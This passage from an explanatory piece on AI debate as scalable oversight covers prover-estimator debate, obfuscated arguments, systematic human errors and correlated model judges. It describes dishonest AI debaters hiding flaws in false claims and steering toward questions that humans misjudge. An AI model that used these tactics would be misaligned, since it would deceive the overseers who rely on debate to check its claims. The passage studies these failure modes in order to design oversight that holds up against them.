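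Even for a simple computation with K = 1, settling one challenge takes about 20 million human judgments by the published formula, and no project could collect that many for each challenge. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The theorem's main point is that the number does not grow with the length of the computation if K stays fixed.

### A fixed judge in the later work

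Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address a different problem, in which a dishonest debater can split a false claim so that nobody can find the false part. For example, the debater can claim that a very large number has no factors and divide the possible factors into ranges. A quick test may show the number does have factors, but the opponent may be unable to tell which range contains one.

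In the new protocol, one system, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives each part a probability. The prover then picks a part and must label its probability too high or too low. A human answers only in the last round.

Although this work builds on the 2023 paper, it assumes an oracle with one fixed answer to each question. The estimator's probabilities express its uncertainty about that answer, not how people would split. A population of judges satisfies this assumption only once someone turns it into a single judge, for instance by appointing one person or fixing a majority rule. Under a majority rule, the answers can still be inconsistent with each other because of the discursive dilemma.

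The protocol also works best with arguments that do not depend on small differences in their parts. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies support the drug still holds even if a few prove to be flawed. An honest prover may be unable to win with an argument that fails if any one of its 39 steps is wrong, although the protocol still protects against dishonest provers.

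Supporting each claim with a vote over several pieces of evidence can make an argument sturdier. But safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check. The same caution applies to a vote among judges.

### When judges are wrong in the same direction

More sampling gives a more precise estimate of the share of judges who give each answer, but it can't show that the majority is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in this kind of oversight. The 2023 paper leaves open whether its results extend to an oracle that is wrong on some questions.

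*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) sketches a partial answer. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may change the human answers to a small share ε of questions however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any errors in that share of answers. If ε is 1%, for example, an argument that relies on one vulnerable answer fails, but one that reaches the same conclusion in several ways may succeed.

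The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they usually see, but debaters can steer towards strange questions that people get wrong far more often. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Irving suggested comparing ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. He also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lowering it a little.

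Both suggestions suit questions that have a right answer. If 60% of judges accept a risk and 40% don't, a more expert team may clarify the facts, but it can't show that the 40% are wrong.

Replacing the judges with a trained model can add new errors. If the model has learned that 70% of people would say yes when the true share is 45%, every position in the tree uses the same wrong figure. Taking 25 samples from the model makes yes look more certain, whereas asking 25 people would probably reveal the error. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems that do research more correlated than those of people. It adds that existing forms of debate may not work in such cases because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.
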